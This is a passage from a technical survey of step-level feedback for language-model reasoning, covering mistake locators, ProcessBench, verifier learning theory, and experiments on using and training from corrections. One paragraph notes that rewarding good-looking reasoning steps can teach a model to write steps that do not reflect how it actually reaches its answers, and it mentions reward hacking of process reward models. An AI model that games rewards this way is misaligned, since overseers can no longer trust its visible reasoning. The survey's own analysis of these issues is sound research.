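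Some chains with a right answer also contained a mistake, and correcting them turned up to 11% of the right answers into wrong ones. On the object-tracking task, correction fixed 44% of wrong answers but spoiled 6.7% of right ones. At those rates, it would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69% but lower it from 99% to 93%, with break-even at about 87%. The percentages of spoiled answers are rough because on most tasks they come from only 45 chains.

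To test how accurate a locator must be, the researchers simulated locators that gave the correct step some of the time and a random one otherwise. On most tasks, gains began to exceed losses at an accuracy of about 60 to 70%. They also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes, always testing it on a task left out of its training. It beat the larger model's prompted answers on four of five tasks, but its accuracies, between 6% and 38%, were still well below that range.

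### ProcessBench and its successors

A year later, ProcessBench tested models on the same task with much harder problems. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from the four sets in the table of right answers above. A locator has to name the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. Its score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with a mistake and its accuracy on solutions without one. A locator that finds 60% of the mistakes and recognizes 90% of the correct solutions scores 72, while one that always answers "no mistake" scores 0.

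| Locator | Kind | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model, labels from completions | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic that reasons at length | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic that reasons at length | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

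The models in the table are all from 2024, so it is better evidence about kinds of locator than about what current models can do. Critics that reason at length did best, and the gap was widest on the hardest problems. An F1 of 82.4 implies that o1-mini found at least 70% of the first mistakes in the Omni-MATH solutions, whatever its accuracy on correct solutions. The process reward model trained on human labels did far better than the one trained on labels from completions. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the completion-based labels, though the two reward models also started from different language models.

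Later work partly supports them. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) found that labels based on how much each step moves the model towards the right answer gave better scores on all four parts of ProcessBench than labels from completions. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low on ProcessBench. The paper's own method improved on an ordinary process reward model with the same training set-up by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step-level supervision, had the best overall result in the comparison, so automatic labels hadn't yet replaced that kind of data.

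Newer benchmarks test more than finding the first mistake. According to *GPRM* (2026), PRMBench requires the locator to find every wrong step, and Agent Error Bench requires it to find the earliest critical error in the record of an AI agent, a program that acts through a series of steps such as web searches and purchases. The harder version of Agent Error Bench also requires the locator to name the part of the agent responsible. The full version of a benchmark used in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also requires an explanation and a correction, though the paper tests only the location.

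Labelling every step again raises the question of how to label the steps after the first mistake. The mutual-information paper treats all of them as wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers tool-using agents, also carries errors forward to later steps in its standard labels, but it tries a version that judges each step on its own.

Wolf and colleagues assume that, for every first mistake the learner keeps making, reflection will eventually identify it with reasonable probability. High average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't establish this, because the benchmark averages over different solutions. A locator could find 88% of mistakes but always miss those caused by one particular misconception, and a learner with that misconception would not improve however many comments it received.

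### Planted mistakes and long searches

Wolf and colleagues tested their assumption on mistakes they had planted. In one set of problems, a chain of random arithmetic operations contained one wrong result, and all the later calculations were correct but carried the error forward. In another, each step merged two terms of a long linear equation, again with one wrong result. A small model, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, had to name the earliest error. In a histogram of how many steps late its answers were, a substantial share were exactly right, and a thin tail named later steps.

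This makes it plausible that a small model can find some first mistakes without help. But the conditions were favourable, because each chain had one mistake and clear boundaries between steps, and the model could find the mistake by redoing each calculation. The test also did not measure whether a model gets better at naming a mistake after making it several times, which the theorem allows for.

ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, whereas one response from a current reasoning model can run to thousands of words and contain several abandoned attempts. The first false line in such a response may be harmless because the model later retracts it. The mistake worth finding is the first one that still affects the current attempt, and finding it means working out which earlier lines that attempt still relies on.

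The work on backtracking search gives some reason to doubt that models do this well. Whether a solver should continue or back up depends only on its current position, not on how it got there. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on complete records of 3-SAT searches. They collected 28,420 pairs of records that had reached the same position by different routes. The transformer's preferred action was the same in only 71% of the pairs. When they changed the network so that it had no access to earlier decisions, the preferred action was always the same. When the trained networks were given only the problem and the current position, the modified one solved 93.4% of the problems and the ordinary one 4.8%.

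The models also had trouble when the relevant facts were scattered through the record. In a task where the model had to confirm that a search had visited all k branches, accuracy fell roughly as r^k, where r is the chance of retrieving one fact correctly. With r = 0.99 and 64 facts to collect, accuracy would be 53%. Writing the list of visited branches next to each decision fixed the problem. The models were networks of about six million parameters trained from scratch on puzzles, and the paper says only that large language models may fail in the same way. If they do, a locator would work better reading a clean copy of the current attempt than the whole response.

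### How many examples a checker needs

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) define a checker as a rule that takes a problem and the solution's steps so far, and outputs "yes" if the last step is legitimate and "no" otherwise. They run it on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The first "no" marks the first mistake, and the checker's later outputs don't matter.

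Suppose one of N candidate checkers is perfect, and each training example is a random solution labelled with its first wrong step, if it has one. Any checker that fits

(1/ε) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))

examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, misjudge at most a fraction ε of new solutions from the same source. For a million candidates, 5% error and 95% confidence, that is 337 labelled solutions. The proof is the same as for the rules in the previous section, and if the candidates have VC dimension d instead, the number again grows as d log L.

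The condition "from the same source" is a serious restriction. A learner that uses the checker rewrites rejected steps until the checker accepts them, and its solutions no longer resemble the training examples. Balcan and colleagues point out that the feedback itself causes this change.

Suppose the checker for the five-dial lock always accepts the right digit but also accepts each wrong one with probability 5%, and the learner tries digits in random order until the checker accepts one. At each dial, there is about a 20% chance that the checker accepts a wrong digit before the learner reaches the right one, so all five digits are right only a third of the time. The learner's search tends to find the wrong digits that the checker accepts, so a small error rate on random solutions becomes a large one on accepted solutions.

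Balcan and colleagues therefore also study checkers that accept every correct solution and reject every faulty one at its first wrong step, however the learner arrived at it. The checker may fail to do this on at most a fraction ε of problems. To train it, they take problems that come with all their correct solutions. At each point in a correct solution, they automatically generate every next step that departs from all the correct solutions and use it as a negative example. On the lock, one demonstration yields 45 negative examples, which are the same 45 failed openings that limit a learner with first-mistake feedback. The formula for the number of problems needed stays the same, so 337 are enough, although each now supplies many more labels.

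This works only if the number of possible steps is finite, and listing them is feasible only if there are fairly few. Like the marker with a single model answer, it also counts any correct solution missing from the answer key as wrong.

We can use a checker this good to solve any problem that has one correct solution. We offer it candidates for the first step until it accepts one, then do the same for each later step. On the lock this takes at most 50 questions. Finding the first dead end is therefore about as hard as solving the problem, as long as there are few candidates per step. This limits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that validating is often much easier than searching. Validating a finished solution can be much easier. In 3-SAT, for example, anyone can check a completed list of trues and falses against the conditions, but no efficient method is known for finding a list that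 satisfies them, even when exactly one exists. However, that check doesn't identify the learner's first wrong choice.

Learning a checker takes many more examples when a problem has many correct solutions and the training data shows only one of them, picked at random. A solution missing from the data might then be wrong, or it might be correct but not picked. Balcan and colleagues therefore accept a solution only if every candidate checker that fits the data accepts it. This rule never accepts a faulty solution, but it needs a lot of data before it stops rejecting correct ones, because the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of candidates, N, instead of its logarithm. With a million candidates, guaranteeing that the rule accepts at least 95% of the correct solutions on 95% of problems takes about 277 million examples. They show that growth of this order is sometimes unavoidable.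 Far fewer examples can be enough if the candidates have a small VC dimension and, for any two candidates, the list also includes the checker that accepts only what both accept.

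## What models gain from located mistakes, corrections and demonstrations

With first-mistake feedback, a learner on the five-dial lock fails at most 45 times because it never tries an opening that has already failed. A language model may instead repeat a wrong step after reading an accurate comment on it, or fix that step and make a mistake elsewhere. Researchers have tested how well models use comments by letting them retry the same problem after a comment, as on the lock, and by training them on comments and then testing them on new problems.

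### Three levels of help on a sliding puzzle

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models the 8-puzzle. The puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a 3-by-3 grid, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Each model had to write a complete list of moves without running any code. A program then carried out the moves until one broke the rules, either by moving a tile that wasn't next to the gap or by returning to an earlier board.

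A model that failed could make up to three more attempts under each of three conditions. After an illegal move or a loop, it always continued from the board just before the bad move.

- Repeat: the model saw only the board, with no comment.
- Specific: it also learned what had gone wrong, for example that moving tile 6 was illegal.
- Suggestive: it also learned how many moves the shortest solution from that board would take.

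Each model tried 50 puzzles with three different prompts. These are its best results:

| Model | Best rate on the first attempt | Best rate after further attempts | Condition that gave the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | Suggestive |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | Repeat |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2% | 18% | Repeat, tied with suggestive |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | None |

Schepanowski and Ling use the repeat condition as a control, but on the lock it already provides much of what first-mistake feedback does, because the model keeps all its legal moves. The specific comment adds only that a certain tile can't move, which a careful player could see from the board. The comparison therefore tests whether spelling out the mistake helps, and for two of the models it apparently didn't.

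Extra attempts probably explain part of GPT-5-Thinking's rise to 68%. If all the puzzles were equally hard, four independent attempts with a 30% chance each would solve 76% of them without any help. The puzzles surely differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, four attempts with a 2% chance each would solve only 8%, so keeping its progress probably helped.

When the prompt contained worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, both GPT-5 models solved fewer puzzles as the feedback became more detailed. Extra detail can't hurt a learner on the lock, because the learner can always ignore it.

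Illegal moves and loops persisted throughout. In one run without comments, Gemini-2.5-Pro tried to move tile 2 when it wasn't next to the gap, received the same board back and began its next attempt with the same illegal move. A comment can prevent this kind of repetition. In another run, GPT-5-Thinking correctly used a comment about a loop caused by tile 2. It chose tile 3 instead and made nine legal moves before an illegal one ended the attempt.

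In the last experiment, a program listed the legal moves and the model chose one at a time, up to a limit of 50. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking looped back to an earlier board in every run. GPT-5-mini usually kept moving until it reached the limit, and it made nearly 47 moves on average to get about six moves closer to the goal. The loops are partly due to the set-up, which showed the model its previous move but not the earlier boards.

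A learner with a list of visited boards would avoid loops but might still do poorly. The player can undo any legal move, so no board is a dead end, and crossing one off rules out very little. With 181,440 solvable boards, a learner that can't tell which moves bring it closer to the solution would rarely finish within 50 moves. The count for the lock is low because each failure rules out a whole branch of the tree.

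### Ten rounds of detailed comments

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the feedback nearly ideal. After each wrong answer, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the right answer and, where available, the full solution. It then told the first model which step was wrong and how to reach the answer, while a filter removed the answer itself. The first model had up to ten rounds and could see all its earlier attempts and the comments on them. A good comment of this kind contains at least as much information as a correction on the lock.

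Three Llama models answered more questions correctly when they received detailed comments. Llama-4-Maverick solved 14 of 30 problems from the AIME 2024 competition when told only that its answers were wrong, and 22 with detailed comments. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the comments raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 96.5%. The other two models gained between 6.6 and 33.3 percentage points on the same tests.

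With bare verdicts, Maverick did worse on GPQA than random guessing would, although it could see every option it had already tried. Each question has four options, so random guessing without any memory would succeed within ten attempts 94% of the time, and a learner that never repeats a rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt at the latest. On two other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues found that models often stuck to one or two options however many times they were wrong. The Llama models chose words without any randomness, which may have made such repetition more likely.

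With detailed comments, accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of an ideal model that uses all the feedback it receives. Even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. To find out why, they had o4-mini sort the remaining failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking.

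| Test | Failures attributed to not using the feedback | Failures attributed to poor feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | 86–100% | 0–14% |
| TriviaQA | 72% | 25–28% |
| MMLU Pro | 63–65% | 28–31% |

Jiang and colleagues call the first category feedback resistance, but it may also include cases where the model accepted the feedback. A model that accepts a correction to step 3 and then makes a mistake in step 7 still gives a wrong answer, although in the lock example this would count as progress. In one test, where models had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of a different number system, none scored above 20%, even after ten rounds. They may have understood the comments and still been unable to do the arithmetic.

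The researchers also tried to enforce the rule against repetition. In each round, the model wrote 25 answers with some added randomness, and a program discarded any the model had already given. If none were left, the program submitted a repeat. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but not to the ideal level. The rule excludes only wrong final answers, not the steps that produced them, so on an open question each failure still rules out very little. A model can repeat the same mistake in line 2 and still reach a new wrong answer each time.

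Jiang and colleagues found no sign that high confidence, familiar subject matter or long solutions made models less receptive to comments. Different models also failed on different questions. The researchers have no explanation for the effect. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may use comments better.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how well a large and a small model improve flawed responses with and without comments, though the comments are on whole responses, not steps. On 1,000 naturally occurring cases, comments raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. When the researchers had introduced the flaws, the shares rose from 86.3% to 95.6% and from 42.7% to 77.9%, respectively. The small model gained more, but even with comments it failed to fix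 nearly half of the naturally occurring issues.

### Resuming from the mistake or from its correction

Tyen and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that models repaired more answers when they were told the true location of the first mistake. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measure the value of the location and the value of the correction separately, on much harder problems. They chose 334 competition problems that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model then compared one of its failed attempts with a reference solution, named the first wrong step and wrote a replacement for it. Finally, it made new attempts from different starting points.

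| Starting point of the new attempts | Problems solved at least once | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| The failed attempt up to the located mistake | 31 | 0.073% |
| The same, with the wrong step left in | 29 | 0.071% |
| The same, with a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| The same, with a correction written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
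| The same, with a correction from a larger model that saw the reference solution | 101 | 2.87% |

(The paper gives the number of new attempts as 32 per problem, but then 40 solved problems would require a success rate of at least 0.37%. The rates would fit about 128 attempts.)

Resuming from a correct opening made no clear difference to the model's chance of success, or even lowered it slightly, whereas on the lock it always raises the chance. Leaving the wrong step in was also hardly worse than removing it, though on the lock it would make success impossible. Some of the located mistakes may not have been fatal, or the model may have noticed and retracted them later. When the researchers removed a wrong step, the model may also have written much the same step again, since nothing in the text marked it as wrong. The experiment therefore tests resumption without ruling out the failed step,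 which is the other half of first-mistake feedback.

Resuming with the correction made a correct attempt about 21 times as likely as resuming without it. If a model has probability p of writing a correct step at the located position, supplying that step multiplies its chance of success by 1/p, so a factor of 21 corresponds to a model that would write a correct step there about once in 21 tries. This is a rough average, because a few problems with many successes can dominate the rate. The number of problems solved rose by a factor of 2.6.

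Most of this gain came from the reference solution. Without it, the corrections raised the success rate by a factor of only 2.4. The model had also read the whole solution before writing the replacement, so it could include more than one step's worth of information, although the researchers discarded replacements that contained the final answer.

Yang and colleagues also compared corrections with partial demonstrations, each a passage from the first third of the reference solution. On 176 problems, attempts with a partial demonstration solved 11, those with a correction solved 18, and those with both solved 25. But they had selected these problems because 16 earlier attempts with partial demonstrations had failed, which puts the demonstrations at a disadvantage.

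An imperfect locator can be useful on easier problems. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction*, trained a small model to estimate how likely each step was to lead to the right answer. GPT-4o then rewrote its solution from the first step that scored below a threshold, for up to five rounds. With this method, GPT-4o averaged 94.1% accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems, compared with 91.7% when it wrote ten separate solutions and a scoring program picked one. The stepwise method also used 77.8% fewer tokens.

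That saving came mainly from stopping as soon as the locator accepted a solution, while the comparison method always wrote ten. The theory predicts a saving from resumption, but GPT-4o got 86.7% of these problems right in a single attempt. At that success rate, a five-step solution takes 1.15 tries on average with independent attempts and 1.14 with resumption, so resumption could save almost nothing. Locating mistakes can also lead a model to change correct answers to wrong ones. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo on school problems, revision turned 13.7% of answers from wrong to right and 5.3% from right to wrong.

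### Training with labels on steps

In all these experiments, the model loses the comment when it starts a new problem. Training is supposed to make the benefit last. The early comparisons of outcome and step labels used mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that the two kinds led to similar final-answer accuracy on school problems, but that step-level feedback was better at reducing faulty reasoning behind right answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and found that a reward model trained on step labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on outcomes. Its human labels were published as PRM800K. They stop at the first mistake in each solution, so they contain first-mistake feedback in the sense used here. In that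 comparison, however, the labels improved a model that judges solutions, not the one that writes them.

*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used step labels to train the model that writes the solutions. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. A program checked the final answers, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was given the reference solution, marked each intermediate step right or wrong. Training then made the steps marked right more probable and those marked wrong less probable, compared with the model before training. A second part of the objective did the same for whole solutions, based on their final answers. If none of the eight solutions was right, the researchers added the reference solution to the training data as a demonstration.

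One of the baselines, KTO, uses the same kind of objective without the step labels. Lin and colleagues also limited every method to the same number of solutions per problem, so comparing their method with KTO is a fairly clean test of what step labels add. They report that their method beat the baselines on several tests. Their headline result is a rise from 53.4% to 63.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. However, they describe this difference both as an improvement through training and as a lead over the baselines, so it's unclear how much of it came from the step labels.

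Developers may also have a reason to withhold step-level feedback. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) describes keeping automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for steps that look good may learn to write such steps whether or not they reflect how it reaches its answer, and people could then learn less about its behaviour from reading them. Yang and colleagues mention a related problem, reward hacking, in earlier work with process reward models. The learner on the lock can't exploit its feedback in these ways, because the feedback is always right and its attempts serve only to open the lock.

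### Training on corrections, demonstrations and comments

Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own corrections. They started with about 4,500 problems that the model had failed in all of at least 64 attempts, and kept the 1,076 for which a correction led to at least one right answer in 32 tries. They first trained the model to reproduce the opening of its failed attempt followed by the corrected step. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers.

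Reinforcement learning alone has the same difficulty here as outcome feedback has on the lock. It compares several solutions to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from that problem when all of them are wrong. This was true of more than 80% of the problems at the start of training. Other versions of the experiment first trained the model on whole solutions or gave it hints during reinforcement learning.

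| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| The same, with partial demonstrations as hints | 16.9 | 29.9 |
| Full demonstrations, then reinforcement learning on outcomes | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| Complete rewrites of the model's own solutions, then the same | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| Corrections, then the same | 25.6 | 34.9 |

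The averages here cover only the test sets, while the paper's average also includes the training problems. Corrections added 3.0 points over outcomes alone, and 2.2 points on IMO-AnswerBench, from which the researchers used only 40 problems. This advantage is modest, and the experiment covers a single small model. The version with hints also used a different set of training problems.

Contrary to what the lock example suggests, a model trained on demonstrations of full solutions ended up worse than one with no further training. The solutions came from people or from a stronger model, Gemini, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct would very rarely have produced such text itself. Training on them made its choice of words more random, which Yang and colleagues think hindered the reinforcement learning that followed. With corrections, the model learned mostly from its own text, because the corrections were usually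 under 200 tokens long in solutions that averaged nearly 7,000.

However, the corrections came from the same demonstrations, because the model needed the reference solutions to write them. In this experiment, the corrections made better use of solutions the researchers already had, but they didn't replace those solutions with something easier to provide, as corrections can on the lock.

Yang and colleagues also varied how much of the corrected solution the model learned to reproduce and counted how many of 235 problems it then solved at least once.

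| What the model learned to reproduce | Problems solved | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The opening and the correction | 202 | 7.71% |
| The correction without the opening | 162 | 2.87% |
| The opening, the correction and the rest of the solution | 111 | 2.31% |

A correction is of little use once the model has stopped writing the opening that the correction follows, which explains the second row. The third row is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the model had a complete solution that it had mostly written itself. The researchers suggest that copying one ending makes the model less likely to explore others.

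*Search, Fail, Recover* compares training on correct solutions alone with training on correct solutions plus failed attempts. An exact checker labels each failed branch, and the model learns to return to the step where the branch departed from a workable path.

| Task | Model | Training problems | Correct solutions only | With failed branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a hidden graph | Qwen3-0.6B | 300 | 3.8% | 76.5% |
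| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 1,200 | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | Qwen3-4B | 1,200 | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle | Qwen3-4B | 3,035 | 29.4% | 50.4% |

(The abstract puts the Blocksworld gain at 13 points, but the detailed results show 21.)

The gain is very large on the hidden graph, where the model is shown only the moves available from its current position. It can't avoid every dead end, so it has to be able to backtrack. After training on failed branches, it backtracked about twice per problem and returned to exactly the right point in 48% of cases.

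The other gains have less to do with backtracking. Over three runs in Blocksworld, the trained model solved nearly 700 tasks that the baseline didn't, but backtracking contributed to only about 11% of these. The model had also seen many more examples, including successful paths it had found itself, and these may account for much of the rest. On mixed Sudoku, a fresh model trained on all the collected data at once reached 69–74%, so part of the improvement to 82% came from repeating the cycle of exploring and training. Extra training on failed paths made the backtracking more accurate but usually lowered the number of puzzles solved.

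Sudoku also provides some evidence on the rule against repetition. When the model backtracks, the program normally deletes the failed branch, so nothing stops the model from trying it again. Leaving a short note about what failed and why clearly raised the success rate.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proposes a way to train on written comments of any kind. The model answers a problem x₀, receives a comment and writes a revised answer y₁. Training then makes good revised answers more likely in response to the problem alone. If x₁ stands for the problem together with the first answer and the comment, the objective is the average of

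π(y₁ | x₀) / π_ref(y₁ | x₁) · A(x₀, y₁),

where π gives the model's probabilities, π_ref is a reference for comparison, and A measures how good the revised answer is. If π_ref is the distribution that produced the revised answers, the ratio corrects exactly for the help the model received, and the average equals the expected value of A for answers written without a comment.

The comment therefore changes the source of the model's training examples, but not the goal of training. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on its own and half the time after a comment. A thousand revised answers then contain about 500 successes to learn from instead of one. The comments thus improve coverage, in the sense used earlier for recorded attempts. But the ratio is small for most of these successes because the model would rarely have written them unaided, so a method that applies the exact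 correction gives each of them little weight.

### Measured gains and predicted gains

None of these experiments compares all four kinds of feedback on the same problems with everything else held fixed. Yang and colleagues come closest, and their results differ from the counts for the lock at two of the three steps.

| Change in feedback | Average attempts on the five-dial lock | Result in Yang and colleagues' experiments |
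|---|---|---|
| From a verdict to a location | 50,000.5 to 23.5 | No gain from resuming at the located mistake |
| From a location to a correction | 23.5 to 5.5 | Success about 21 times as likely per attempt |
| From a correction to a demonstration | 5.5 to just under 2 | After training, the test average is 34.9 with corrections and 21.2 with demonstrations |

One likely reason for the first difference is that every step of the lock is equally hard, while a real problem may have one hard step among many easy ones. Suppose a model solves a 100-step problem once in 1,000 attempts and doesn't learn from its failures. If all the steps are equally hard, it gets each one right 93% of the time. Alternatively, it may get 99 steps right every time and the other only once in 1,000 tries.

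| Where the difficulty lies | Attempts from scratch | With locations | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 100 steps | 1,000 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| In a single step | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Nearly all the gain comes from knowing the location of the mistake when the difficulty is spread evenly across the steps, but the location doesn't help when the difficulty lies in one step, because the model could already write the steps it keeps. Yang and colleagues' results look much more like the second case. In the failed attempts they examined, more than 60% of the first mistakes came after the 50th step, so the model could evidently write many correct steps before reaching one that required an idea it couldn't produce.

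In the second case, locations could still help a learner that avoids repeating failed steps, provided that it has only a few plausible wrong steps to rule out. The theory of Wolf and colleagues relies on this behavior, since each identified mistake becomes less likely in later attempts. The retries from the located mistake didn't test it, because the model didn't see which step had failed. The models in *Feedback Friction* saw their failed attempts but often repeated the same answers.

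The difference for demonstrations has another cause. The trained models had to solve new problems, where full chains are guaranteed to do no harm only if one of the learner's candidate rules could have produced them. That condition may not hold when a small model learns from solutions written by people or by a much stronger model.

The largest gain in these experiments, from 3.8% to 76.5%, came on the hidden graph, the task most like the lock. A checker identified every failure exactly, the model chose each step from a short list of moves, and wrong choices led to dead ends that the model could detect and avoid. Even there, some of the gain may come from the extra training examples.
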